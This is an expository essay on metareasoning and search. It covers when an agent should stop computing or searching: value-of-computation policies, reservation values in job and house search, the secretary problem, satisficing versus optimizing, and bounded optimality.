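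In other problems, no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough. Suppose the agent knows that the second option's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal chance. It then needs to track only how far successes are ahead of failures or behind them. For a suitable penalty per simulation, the best policy is to continue until the difference is two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, but each pair has a 4/9 chance of giving one success and one failure, which puts the agent back where it started, with the same reason to continue. In an unlucky run, the total penalty can therefore exceed what the decision was worth, even if the agent makes no mistake at any step.

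Solving the full process is usually impractical. Lin and colleagues found in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) that it can take appreciably more computing than the original planning problem, so practical agents approximate the solution.

### Blinkered estimates

The blinkered policy, an approximation from Hay and colleagues, calculates for each option what the agent would gain if all its remaining computations were about that option. Unlike the one-step rule, it can account for any number of future computations, but only if they are all about the same option. That is enough for the two-part plan, since both parts belong to B, and the blinkered policy gives the full 3.25.

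The policy saves work by replacing one large problem with a small one for each option, in which the agent compares that option with the best of the rest. Its estimate is at least the one-step value and at most the true value. The policy can still miss plans in which the agent examines one option first and then, depending on the result, another.

Hay and colleagues compared several policies on simulated problems with 25 options, each with an unknown success rate. They scored each policy by how far its choice fell short of the best option, plus a penalty for each simulation it ran. The blinkered policy did best. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty was reduced, because it soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice.

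Blinkered estimates require each computation to concern only one option. Delivery routes don't meet this condition because many share roads. A traffic check on one bridge changes the estimates for every route that crosses it.

These policies also need probabilities for what each computation might show, and Simon objected that searchers often don't have them. For such cases, Hay and colleagues derive an upper limit on the value of further simulations using only the results so far and the range of possible outcomes. Like the optimality gap, this limit can give an agent a reason to stop.

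They tried this limit in a program for the board game Go, which chooses moves by simulating the rest of the game many times. The program stopped early when the limit fell below a threshold and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the standard method for choosing simulations. This result doesn't measure the effect of stopping early alone, because the program also used the limit to decide which moves to simulate. Stopping early helped most with an intermediate number of simulations per move. With too few, it led to poor moves, and with plenty, the saved simulations added little.

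### Learning the value from practice

Callaway and colleagues let a program learn from practice to estimate the value of computation. The program starts from two quantities that are easier to calculate: the one-step gain, which is usually too low because it leaves out later computations, and the value of perfect information, which is usually too high because it is calculated as if the agent will learn everything. The true gain lies between them, so the program takes a weighted average of the two and subtracts a multiple of the cost to allow for later steps. In problems with many unknowns, the average also includes the value of perfect information about only the unknowns that the computation concerns.

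For the two-part plan, the one-step gain is 0 and perfect information is worth 6.25. Weighting them equally gives 3.125, which exceeds the cost of 2, so an agent using those weights would reveal the first part. The program finds good weights by testing different sets on many simulated decisions and keeping the set with the highest payoff after costs.

In one test, Callaway and colleagues examined when to stop deliberating. The agent has to make a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a share price will rise. It can first run up to 29 computations, each of which gives one piece of evidence for one answer or the other and subtracts a fixed amount from its reward. A correct prediction adds 1 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 1. The problem is small enough that they could calculate the best possible policy by working backwards and compare the learned policy with it.

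They first checked how well the one-step gain, the value of perfect information and the cost together predicted the true value of computation. These three quantities accounted for between 90.8% and 100% of its variation, depending on how much a computation cost. At a cost of 0.001, the best-fitting formula relied mainly on the value of perfect information. At 0.1, it was identical to the one-step rule, as one would expect when at most one computation is worth its cost.

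The program then learned its weights in 500 rounds of 2,500 simulated predictions, and the researchers tested it on 3,000 new ones. Its score was at most 5.19% below the best possible at every cost level, and the difference was too small to detect for costs above 0.0025. The learned policy beat the one-step rule by 6.78% to 35.8% wherever the best policy made more than one observation.

Callaway and colleagues then tested choices among two to five options, followed by planning, where the agent picks a path through a branching tree and can give up some reward to reveal the reward at any point in the tree. The scores are average rewards minus the cost of computation, and for planning they are per step of the path.

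| Policy | Choosing among options | Planning a path |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | too slow to compute for large trees |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One-step | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always analyse to the limit | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The blinkered policy did slightly better than the learned policy where each computation concerned one option. In planning, where many paths share the same points, the blinkered policy had to be adapted, and the learned policy did better. Analysing to the limit did by far the worst in both settings, because these averages include problems in which computation was heavily penalised.

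These were all small artificial problems, and the program had an exact model of how much time each computation would take and what it might reveal. A delivery firm would have to build such a model from records of past searches, and the learned weights would be no better than the model.

In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) used the value of computation to train language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A model wrote four chains of reasoning for each practice question. The researchers scored each chain by how much it raised the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for length, and trained the model on the chains that scored above average for that question. They compared this with a standard method that keeps any chain leading to a correct answer. On a model with eight billion parameters, their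 method produced an average of 146 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, compared with 215 for the standard method. Accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 61.9%, a difference within the margin of error. The models trained with their method also wrote less on easy questions than on hard ones. Because the score requires the correct answer, it can be used only in training, and afterwards the model has to rely on whatever it has learned about which questions deserve more reasoning.

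### How people spend their thinking time

People rarely calculate the value of computation, but they may behave roughly as if they did. In *The allocation of time in decision-making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) predicted that someone who divides their time well will decide faster when one option is clearly better. They timed people making 27 choices between payments at different dates, and a model based on this prediction explained 54% of the variation in average decision time.

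Chess allows a much larger test, because engines can estimate how much a player could gain by thinking. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. For each position, they had the chess engine Stockfish choose a move twice, first searching one move ahead and then fifteen, counting each player's moves separately. They defined the benefit of thinking as the difference in the probability of winning between the two choices, as estimated by the deeper search, so the benefit was zero when both choices were the same.

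Players spent longer on positions where the benefit was greater at all eleven of the site's standard time limits. In games with ten minutes per player, they took about 6.7 seconds longer when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was somewhat stronger among better players, though Russek and colleagues call this difference modest.

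A player can't know before thinking whether a deep search would change the move. The researchers therefore also estimated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look similar and their values are uncertain. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did, even in positions where the deep search confirmed the obvious move. Thinking didn't improve the move in those positions, but a player who couldn't be sure of that beforehand had good reason to check.

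Russek and colleagues also measured how much using time lowers a player's chance of winning, by comparing how often players won from similar positions with different amounts of time on the clock. Each extra second lowered the chance more when a player had already spent longer on the move, and when little time was left. If players thought only when the benefit exceeded this loss, their thinking time would rise quickly at first as the benefit grew and then level off, much as the study observed. Real players adjusted less to the time left than this rule predicts, and they were slowest in the middle of their allotted time, perhaps because they had memorized their opening moves.

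The study shows that players respond to the value of thinking, but not that they think for the right length of time. It also can't establish how they do this, because people take longer over harder choices in many tasks, and in chess the hard positions may often be the ones where more thinking is useful.

*Irrational time allocation in decision-making* (Oud et al., 2016) reports an experiment that separated difficulty from reward. When two options are nearly equal, it is hard to tell which is better, but choosing the worse one loses little reward, so someone with limited time should often stop deliberating and move on. The subjects instead spent too long on choices where the difference in reward was small, and did not respond to incentives to spend the time where more was at stake. They divided their time better when the researchers cut off decisions that were taking too long.

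This is consistent with the earlier table, where computing gained most when the plans looked equally good, because those plans were equal only on average. B could still turn out to be 26 better than A or 14 worse. When two snacks are certain to be within ten cents of each other, more analysis can gain at most ten cents.

People start out not knowing which kind of choice they face. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) acknowledge that people take longer to choose between lotteries of nearly equal value, although their model predicts that people won't waste time on choices that don't matter. Some of that extra time can be reasonable. Suppose two options differ in value by either €4 or ten cents, with equal probability, and the chooser has no idea which is better. A minute's thought has an 80% chance of revealing the better option if the difference is €4, but reveals nothing if it is ten cents.

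Without thinking, the chooser picks the worse option half the time, so the first minute gains 80 cents on average. If that minute brings no answer, the probability that the difference is €4 falls from 1/2 to 1/6, so a second minute would gain only 27 cents and a third only 6. If a minute is worth 30 cents to the chooser, they should think for one minute and, if they still have no answer, pick either option. They will rightly have spent longer on the nearly equal pair than on most pairs with a clear winner.

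## Setting a threshold when options arrive one at a time

People who are selling a house or looking for work usually see one offer at a time, and each new offer takes time and money to obtain. Every step of the search reveals one complete option, so the value of another step is much easier to calculate than for a route planner. If the searcher knows how offers vary and how much time and money each one takes, the best policy is often to set a threshold and take the first offer that meets it.

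### Choosing the number of offers in advance

The first economic model of this kind of search had no threshold. *The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) considers a buyer who wants the lowest price for a standard product and must visit sellers to learn their prices, which can vary. In February 1959, for example, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for the same model of Chevrolet. *Search and the development of the economics of information* (Lippman, 2016) describes Stigler's model as the first to deal explicitly with how people acquire information.

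In Stigler's simplest example, half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who visits one seller expects to pay $2.50. The lowest price found averages $2.25 with two visits, $2.125 with three and about $2.06 with four, so each extra visit saves half as much as the one before. The buyer should add visits as long as the expected saving from one more exceeds its cost. If a visit costs 10 cents, the third is worth making because it saves an average of 12.5 cents, but the fourth would save only 6.25. The buyer should plan three visits and expect to spend $2.425, including the cost of the visits.

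The drawback of this plan is that the buyer chooses the number of visits before hearing any prices. If the first seller asks $2, nobody can beat that price, but the buyer still makes two more visits. If all three sellers ask $3, the buyer stops searching, although another visit would save 50 cents on average. A buyer who stops at the first $2 price makes two visits and spends $2.20 on average.

Choosing the number of offers in advance makes sense when the searcher has to request them all at once. A firm that needs tenders by Friday can't wait for one builder's price before deciding whether to ask another, so it should use Stigler's method to choose how many builders to ask.

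### Calculating the reservation value

In *Economics of Information and Job Search*, McCall (1970) models a worker who decides after each job offer whether to accept it or keep searching. In the basic model, the worker knows how wages vary for someone with their skills, and each offer costs the same to obtain. The best policy is to accept an offer only if it is at or above the reservation value, the level at which the worker is indifferent between accepting and paying to see another offer.

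Suppose each offer for a house is equally likely to fall anywhere between €200,000 and €300,000, and costs the seller €2,000 in advertising, viewings and interest. To simplify the arithmetic, let 0 stand for €200,000 and 1 for €300,000, so each offer costs 0.02.

A seller who already has an offer of *z* gains from another offer *X* only if it is higher, and then the gain is *X* − *z*. If it is lower, the seller keeps *z* and gains nothing. The reservation value is the *z* at which the expected gain just covers the cost:

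cost = E[ max(*X* − *z*, 0) ]

The next offer exceeds *z* with probability 1 − *z*, and when it does, the difference averages (1 − *z*)/2. The expected gain is therefore (1 − *z*)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives *z* = 0.8, so the seller should accept the first offer of at least €280,000.

One offer in five is that high, so the search takes five offers on average. Accepted offers average 0.9 and five offers cost 0.1, so the seller expects to net 0.8. This equals the reservation value, because a seller who is indifferent between accepting 0.8 and continuing must expect to net 0.8 by continuing.

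Under Stigler's method, the same seller would plan to collect six offers. The highest of six averages about 0.857, and collecting them costs 0.12, which leaves 0.737. With a threshold, the seller on average sees fewer offers, accepts a better one and ends up about €6,300 better off.

The one-step rule gives the right answer here, although it can stop a search too early in other problems. Once the seller has an offer above the threshold, getting another is not worth the €2,000 cost, and that remains true because the best offer so far can't get worse. Below the threshold, another offer is worth its cost even if the seller stops immediately afterwards.

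The threshold also stays the same throughout the search. A seller who has rejected ten low offers can't recover the €20,000 they cost, and the next buyer is as likely as the first to offer €280,000. The seller would never want to go back to a rejected offer, so it doesn't matter whether the earlier buyers are still interested. McCall notes that his analysis doesn't change if the worker can keep the best offer so far.

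The following table compares different thresholds for the house.

| Threshold | Offers seen, on average | Average price accepted | Average after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| €250,000 | 2 | €275,000 | €271,000 |
| €270,000 | 3.3 | €285,000 | €278,300 |
| €280,000 | 5 | €290,000 | €280,000 |
| €290,000 | 10 | €295,000 | €275,000 |
| €295,000 | 20 | €297,500 | €257,500 |

Setting the threshold €10,000 too high loses the seller €5,000, compared with €1,700 for setting it €10,000 too low. McCall warned that workers who overestimate the wages on offer stay unemployed too long. A house seller who likewise overestimates every offer by €10,000 sets the threshold at €290,000 and waits for ten offers after planning for five. If the overestimate is €20,000, the threshold is €300,000 and the house never sells.

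The reservation value also shows whether to start searching. McCall used it to argue that some people stop looking for work because they expect less from a search than they get by not working. Similarly, an owner who values staying in the house at €285,000 should not put it up for sale, because selling would bring in only €280,000 on average. If each offer cost €500 to obtain instead of €2,000, the reservation value would be €290,000 and the owner should sell.

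### Choosing which option to examine first

The house seller expects the same range of offers from every buyer, so it doesn't matter who comes first. In other searches, the order matters because some options are riskier or cost more to examine. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes such options as closed boxes. Each box has its own opening cost and probabilities of containing various prizes. The searcher can open the boxes in any order and keeps only the best prize found.

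Weitzman proved that the searcher can calculate a reservation value for each box separately, with the same equation the house seller uses. The best policy is to open the boxes in order from highest reservation value to lowest, and to stop when the best prize so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

Suppose box A pays 10 with probability 0.5, box B pays 20 with probability 0.2, and each pays nothing otherwise and costs 1 to open. For a box that pays *R* with probability *p* and costs *c*, the equation gives *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*. So *z* is 8 for A and 15 for B, and the searcher should open B first, even though opening A alone would yield 4 on average after its cost and opening B alone would yield 3.

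- **Opening B first.** If B pays 20, the searcher stops. If not, the searcher opens A, which is worth 4 after its cost. The expected result is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 6.2.
- **Opening A first.** Even if A pays 10, opening B still makes sense, because a 0.2 chance of gaining another 10 is worth 2 and costs 1. The searcher therefore always opens both. The better prize averages 8 and the boxes cost 2, which leaves 6.0.

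The searcher ends up with the same prize in either order. But a searcher who opens B first can skip A one time in five, which saves 0.2 on average.

In Weitzman's example, a company is looking for a cheaper way to make a product. The "alpha" technology would save 100 or 55 with equal probability, costs 15 to develop and takes one period. "Omega" would save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, costs 20 and takes two periods. At 10% interest per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Alpha is also cheaper to develop, quicker and less risky. Yet starting with omega is worth slightly more, 56.3 against 55.9 for starting with alpha. The reservation values are about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha.

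The size of a box's low prize does not affect its place in the order. If A's low prize were 3 instead of 0, A would be a better box, but its reservation value would still be 8. The reason to open a box early is the chance of a prize good enough to end the search, and a prize of 3 would not end it.

Weitzman warns that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions. The boxes must be independent, the searcher must be able to return to any prize already found, and each box must be opened completely or not at all. Independence fails, for example, when a test drill would show which of ten sites has oil. The drill produces no oil itself, so its reservation value is negative and a searcher following the rule would never pay for it. Results from two route-planning programs are also dependent if both use the same map, because a disappointing plan from one suggests that the map has no good routes.

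### When rejected options are lost

Losing rejected offers made no difference to the house seller because there was always another buyer, but it matters when only a few buyers are left. If only one remains, a seller who rejects the current offer expects €250,000 from the last buyer, minus €2,000, so the seller should accept anything above €248,000. The threshold is about €259,500 with two buyers left and about €265,700 with three. If rejected buyers were willing to wait, the seller could hold out for €280,000 until the last buyer had made an offer, and then take the best offer.

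The secretary problem, a well-known probability puzzle, makes the search harder still. An employer interviews a known number of applicants, *n*, in random order. After each interview, the employer knows only how that applicant compares with the earlier ones, and must hire them immediately or lose them. The employer succeeds only by hiring the best of all *n* applicants.

The best policy is to interview the first *r* applicants without hiring any of them, then hire the next one who is better than everyone before. Suppose the best applicant of all is in position *i*, somewhere after the first *r*. The employer gets that far only if the best of the earlier *i* − 1 applicants was among the first *r*, which has a probability of *r*/(*i* − 1). The best applicant is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance of success is

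(*r*/*n*) × [ 1/*r* + 1/(*r* + 1) + … + 1/(*n* − 1) ]

When there are many applicants, the chance of hiring the best one is close to *x* ln(1/*x*), where *x* is the fraction the employer passes over at the start. This chance peaks at about 37%, when *x* is 1/e, which is also about 37%. With 100 applicants, the employer should pass over the first 37. There is a 37% chance that the best applicant is among them, in which case no later applicant can be better than everyone passed over, and the employer is left with the last person in line.

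The 1/e rule is right only for an employer who considers the second-best applicant no better than the worst. Suppose instead that the employer wants the highest average ability in the person hired, and takes the last applicant if nobody qualifies earlier. If ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the employer still learns only how applicants compare, the best number to pass over is nine of the 100. The average ability of the person hired is then 0.905, compared with 0.802 under the 1/e rule, but the chance of hiring the best applicant falls from 37% to 22%.

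### When the searcher does not know the market

Stigler pointed out that buyers who are new to a market don't know how much prices vary, so they can't know how much to search. He left that problem to others. In McCall's solution, the searcher starts with probabilities for different possible markets, revises them by Bayes' rule after each offer, and recalculates the threshold before deciding whether to accept it.

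This can lead a sensible seller to accept a low offer and reject a higher one. Suppose buyers in a weak market offer €230,000 or €240,000, and buyers in a strong market offer €250,000 or €300,000, with the two offers equally likely in each market. The seller doesn't know at first which market it is. An offer of €240,000 shows the market is weak and nothing better will come, so the seller should accept it. An offer of €250,000 shows the market is strong. The next buyer has an even chance of offering €50,000 more, so the seller should reject the offer and pay €2,000 for another.

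In an unknown market, a seller who gets a run of low offers has reason to lower the threshold, because later buyers may also offer less than expected. Simon advised lowering the standard when satisfactory options are hard to find, but he did not say by how much. Under McCall's method, the threshold should fall only as far as the offers change the seller's estimate of the market. Keeping earlier buyers interested also becomes useful, because after a month of low offers the seller may want to go back to the €270,000 that seemed too little in the first week.

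### Whether a satisficer with the same threshold is different

Suppose two neighbours are selling similar houses, and each will take the first offer of at least €280,000. One is an optimizer who calculated the figure from the market and the cost of finding buyers. The other is a satisficer who needs €280,000 to buy a flat. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, argues that such sellers differ even when they stop at the same point, because they stop for different reasons and need different information.

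The optimizer and the satisficer would also respond differently to a change in the cost of searching. If each offer cost €8,000 to obtain, the optimizer would lower the threshold to €260,000, and if each cost €500, the optimizer would hold out for €290,000. The satisficer would accept €280,000 in both cases. A seller's response to a change in costs is therefore better evidence of which kind they are than a single sale.

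Schmidtz also gives a formula for when a cost-counting optimizer stops. The optimizer multiplies the probability of finding a better option by "the utility of finding a better option", subtracts the cost of further search, and stops if the result is below zero. The formula is correct if that utility means the gain over the option in hand. If the offer in hand is €280,000, the next offer has a 0.2 chance of being better, and better offers exceed it by €10,000 on average. The expected gain is therefore €2,000, which equals the cost of further search.

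But the natural reading is that it means the full value of the better option, because Schmidtz defines the value of stopping as the full value of the best option so far. On that reading, the seller would count €290,000 instead of €10,000 and keep searching. The seller would not stop until an offer reached about €299,300, which would take about 150 offers and cost about €300,000. The formula as printed has no term for the option in hand, which the seller can still accept if the search finds nothing better. With that option included, the rule is to stop when

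*P* × [ *U*(better option) − *U*(option in hand) ] < *C*

where *P* is the probability of finding a better option, *U* is utility and *C* is the cost of further search.

The philosopher Michael Slote goes further in defending satisficers. In a passage of *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) that Schmidtz quotes, someone selling a house takes the first good offer even though waiting a few days for a higher one would involve no cost or risk. Slote holds that this can be rational for a person who is moderate in what they want, and that rational people don't always need a reason for choosing one option over another. This disagreement is about more than words, because an optimizer in the seller's position would wait for the higher offer.

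Schmidtz doubts that our intuitions about this case can ignore the risks of real house sales, where someone who turns down a good offer may never get another. He also considers a seller who receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time and prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so being satisfactory can't be a reason to take the smaller one over the larger. This reasoning doesn't apply to a seller who has only the $200,000 offer and stops looking, because that seller isn't turning down an offer they know is better.

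Slote observes that constant optimizing brings effort and anxiety, which is a better argument for satisficing. Schmidtz accepts it but replies that it applies to optimizing one part of life at a time. Someone who wants their whole life to go well has good reason to settle for a satisfactory house and spend the weeks they save on their children or their work. They may also not care enough about the result to work out when best to stop looking. Schmidtz's example is toothpaste, where learning the odds of finding a better brand could take more effort than the better brand is worth.

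Schmidtz suspects that a fixed standard works best for people who know exactly what they want, and a time limit for people who don't. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told him that he had listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one with at least 85% of them. The first house Rosenberg saw had 85%, so he bought it and had lived there ever since. Schmidtz also allows a buyer who finds a satisfactory house within minutes to raise the standard, since it may have been too low. McCall's searcher would make the same adjustment in an unknown market.

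Goh argues in an undated manuscript, *We Are Optimizers*, that whenever satisficing is rational, it is a form of optimizing. Suppose a seller called Moe has five offers, each 20% higher than the last, and can accept any of them immediately. If he prefers the fourth to the third because it pays more, he has the same reason to take the fifth. If he prefers the fourth for another reason, such as friendship with the buyer, that reason adds to the offer's value, and the fourth may be the best.

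Goh applies the same reasoning to an example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who stayed on the Italian Riviera when she could have gone to Rome, where she would have been happier. Goh supposes that she has seven days of holiday left, that the journey would take one of them, and that a day is worth 12 in Rome and 10 on the Riviera. If the trouble of moving takes 2 off the total for Rome, both plans are worth 70. Staying would be the best choice if moving were slightly more trouble, and would be satisficing if it were slightly less.

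This is a good reply to people who cite such examples as proof that satisficing is rational, because they have usually left out something the chooser cares about. But it makes Goh's conclusion hard to test. If an observer can add a value for friendship, moderation or avoiding trouble after seeing the choice, almost any choice can count as optimizing. Goh admits that the interpretation is flexible, and puts the burden of proof on those who defend satisficing.

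Goh's treatment of endless improvement is less convincing, because options can be ranked even when none of them is best, as with the ever-improving wine. When every option has a better one after it, Goh regards them all as relatively equal, so that stopping anywhere is optimal.

A designer who doesn't know how offers vary or what each one costs can still give a program a fixed threshold. If the threshold is roughly right, the program may lose very little. In the house example, any threshold between €270,000 and €280,000 gives a result within €1,700 of the best.

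### How people search

In laboratory versions of the secretary problem, including those run by Darryl Seale and Amnon Rapoport in the 1990s, people tended to hire sooner than they would under the 1/e rule. This may be reasonable if they value their time, which the mathematical problem leaves out. If each interview reduced the payoff by 0.2% of the prize, the best number of applicants to pass over out of 100 would fall from 37 to about 29.

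Psychologists have mostly studied a different question, which is whether people who want the best are better off than people who settle. In 2002, Barry Schwartz and colleagues published the Maximization Scale, a questionnaire with 13 statements such as "I never settle for second best". *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (Cheek and Schwartz, 2016) reviews the research that followed. In the original studies, high scorers were less happy, less optimistic and less satisfied with life than low scorers, and more prone to regret and depression. These are correlations, so they don't establish that wanting the best makes people unhappy.

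The same review describes Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz's 2006 study of final-year college students looking for jobs. The maximizers' average salary was about $7,500 higher than the satisficers', but the maximizers were less satisfied with their decisions.

The higher salary doesn't show that the maximizers searched well. A higher threshold always raises the average offer a searcher accepts, even when the threshold is too high. Raising the house seller's threshold from €280,000 to €290,000 adds €5,000 to the average price but leaves the seller €5,000 worse off after costs. The students' salaries also don't account for the time and worry that went into finding the jobs. Students who score high on the scale might also earn more for other reasons, such as ambition.

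Several findings in the review may help explain why people with better results feel worse about them. People who apply for more jobs get more offers but also more rejections, and bad outcomes affect mood more than good ones. Maximizers also compare themselves more with others, and in one study they felt regret even after an unexpectedly good result if someone else had done better. In experiments by Ma and Roese (2014), people put into a maximizing frame of mind felt more regret and were more likely to return or exchange what they had chosen.

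Other psychologists have criticized the scale. Nenkov and colleagues (2008) analysed answers from more than 5,000 people and found that the questions measured three things: having high standards, searching for alternatives and finding decisions difficult. High standards were unrelated to happiness, depression or satisfaction with life, but they were associated with regret. People who searched more or found decisions difficult were less satisfied with life, and those who found decisions difficult were also more likely to be depressed. A single total score could therefore make high standards look harmful when the unhappiness was associated with searching more or finding decisions difficult.

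Researchers have since disagreed about which parts of the original scale to keep. Diab and colleagues (2008) built a scale mainly around high standards and found no link with life satisfaction. Turner and colleagues (2012) left out high standards and kept searching and difficulty. By 2016 there were eleven published measures. Cheek and Schwartz, one of whom helped create the original scale, propose that maximizing means aiming to choose the best option and searching through alternatives to find it. They treat regret and difficulty as possible causes or results of maximizing. If they are right, the original total score partly measured one of the effects it was supposed to predict, which weakens the case that maximizing makes people unhappy.

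A high score for searching also doesn't mean someone searches too long. Stigler noted that the cost of a search varies with people's tastes and the value of their time. Someone who enjoys viewing houses should therefore set a higher threshold, and see more houses, than someone who hates it.

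## Making the stopping decision cheap enough to use

The delivery firm's optimizer stopped at eight because it expected another hour to save €4 and cost €30. Making that forecast also takes time. A dispatcher can check in a few seconds how much the last half hour saved. Comparing the evening with a year of records would give a better forecast, but it would take twenty minutes and keep the loading crew waiting at a cost of €10. Choosing between the quick check and the records is another decision about how much to analyse, and making it well would also take time.

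### Deciding how to decide

An agent that may act only after showing that its analysis was worth doing faces what philosophers and economists call a regress. It must first analyse whether that analysis was worth doing, then whether the second analysis was, and so on, and it never acts. If it stops at some level, it relies there on a rule it hasn't shown to be worth following, so no agent can optimize all its decisions, including those about how much to analyse.

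In *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991), the economist Barton Lipman modelled an agent who chooses among actions, ways of choosing an action, ways of choosing among those, and so on. He found conditions under which this sequence has a limit, a set of options so complete that another level would add nothing new. Economists can then consistently describe an agent as choosing optimally with every level counted. But this result doesn't help a dispatcher who has to make a decision by eight o'clock.

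John Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), a survey of the case for modelling people as limited reasoners, is more practical. Adding the effort of deliberation to a problem creates a new problem that is usually harder, and adding the effort of solving the new one makes matters worse. Conlisk accepted that a model has to end this sequence somewhere with a rule that nobody has derived by optimizing, such as a habit learned from experience. That leaves open where to end it. The second problem is often very hard, so an agent can't count on solving it exactly and stopping there.

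### How hard it is to divide thinking time

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, studied three such problems. Their first example is a newspaper company with a fleet of trucks in each of three cities. Orders arrive by midnight, and every fleet needs its routes by five. Each fleet has default routes, and the company knows exactly how much it would save by spending any number of hours improving them. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first fleet and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third fleet, which got no time in the five-hour plan.

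The difficulty is that, for some fleets, the first hours of computing save nothing. Computing time is limited, so the company has to choose which of these fleets to take past that point, much as a hiker with a weight limit chooses what to pack. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

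If each minute of computing saves less than the one before on every fleet, the problem is easy, because the company can give each minute to the fleet where it saves most. But programs often need time to set up before they improve anything. A program that has run out of useful changes from swapping two links of a route at a time can also start finding savings again when it swaps three.

In the second problem, the results of the analysis are uncertain. A robot can stay where it is, which is worth 1, or dig at one of three sites. It has five units of time for tests.

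| Site | Chance of finding the metal | Value if found | Time for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

The tests for silver and copper are always right, and the test for gold is right fourteen times in fifteen. The robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, since copper could not beat a guaranteed 3. If it doesn't find silver, it should test for copper. This plan is worth about 2.28 on average, compared with 2.23 for testing gold first and then silver. Choosing the best first test is NP-hard, even if each option needs at most one test and is worth −1, 0 or 1.

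In the third problem, the agent has to work out what situation it is in. A robot has reached a gap in the floor that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and mistaking one for another could destroy the robot. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because being inside would prove the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should first drop something and listen for it to land, then choose the second test based on the result. The best first test therefore depends on how many tests will follow. This problem is PSPACE-hard in general, so it is probably harder still.

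Conitzer and Sandholm say that their results are not an argument against metareasoning. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, the results rule out a fast method that is exact in every case, but particular cases can be easy. A newspaper with 300 minutes to divide among 100 fleets could take the fleets one at a time and record the largest saving for each number of minutes used so far. That needs about 4.5 million additions, which a computer can do in well under a second.

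Lin and colleagues studied an agent that has a single planning program and repeatedly chooses between running it a little longer and taking the action it currently recommends. They proved that making these choices optimally is at most polynomially harder than solving the planning problem itself. But the proof relies on running the program to the end, recording every state it passes through, and then calculating where it should have stopped. An agent that used this method would therefore find out when to stop only after the program had finished.

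"Polynomially harder" can also mean much harder. If planning takes a million steps, deciding how long to plan could take a million million and still satisfy the theorem. This doesn't conflict with Conitzer and Sandholm, because Lin and colleagues measure difficulty relative to a planning problem that may itself be very hard. Lin and colleagues also assume that the agent knows in advance how its program will proceed. They point out that an agent that divides its time between planning and metareasoning faces the regress again.

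Their remedy is an approximation whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of actions. It assumes that one more round of planning will improve the program's estimates by no more than the last round did, and that no planning will follow. On a simulated grid with shifting winds, the approximation did better than planning for a fixed number of rounds, even when they tuned that number to each setting. When they forecast several rounds ahead, which should have been more accurate, errors accumulated and performance fell.

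Lin and colleagues also suggest a way to check how much an agent could gain from better stopping decisions. On one version of the grid, the agent's starting plan had an average cost of 1,089 and the best possible plan had an average cost of 103.9, so good decisions about planning could reduce the cost by a factor of at most 10.5. On another version, the factor was only 1.8. If the factor is small, a designer has little reason to build an elaborate method for deciding when to stop.

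### Choosing a program instead of an action

The usual way out of the regress is to choose the stopping rule beforehand. The firm could work out once that its searches should take about two hours, set a timer, and not consider the question again. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), give this approach a precise goal and compare it with three older ideas of rationality.

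- A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, given what it knows. Outside trivial environments no such agent exists, because choosing takes time.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that was best when it started. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- An agent with metalevel rationality finds the best combination of computation and action for each decision. I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality. Finding that combination takes computing as well, so the regress begins here.
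- A bounded-optimal agent runs whichever program does best on its machine, in the environment it will face.

A bounded-optimal program can seem wrong when judged on a single evening. For example, a two-hour timer will sometimes end a search just before the firm would have found a large saving. But a program that could recognize such evenings would need extra time every evening, and might lose more than it gained. Russell and Subramanian argue that designers should judge the program as a whole, because they control only the program.

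This ends the regress. A machine with limited memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must be at least as good as all the others, even if nobody knows which. That program can run without first proving that it is the best.

The designer still has to find it, and that search is usually much larger than the search for routes. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that research on metareasoning tends to describe the best solution while neglecting how agents reach it, whether through evolution, development or their own efforts. The regress therefore moves to the designer, who must also stop searching without proof that it was the right time to stop.

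The designer is in a better position than the dispatcher, though, because nobody is waiting in the yard while the designer works. If designing the program takes €2,000 of work and the firm uses it for 500 evenings, it costs €4 an evening. But a mistake in the program also recurs every evening. And the program is only the best one for the environment the designer had in mind, so a rule designed for forty vans may work poorly for four hundred.

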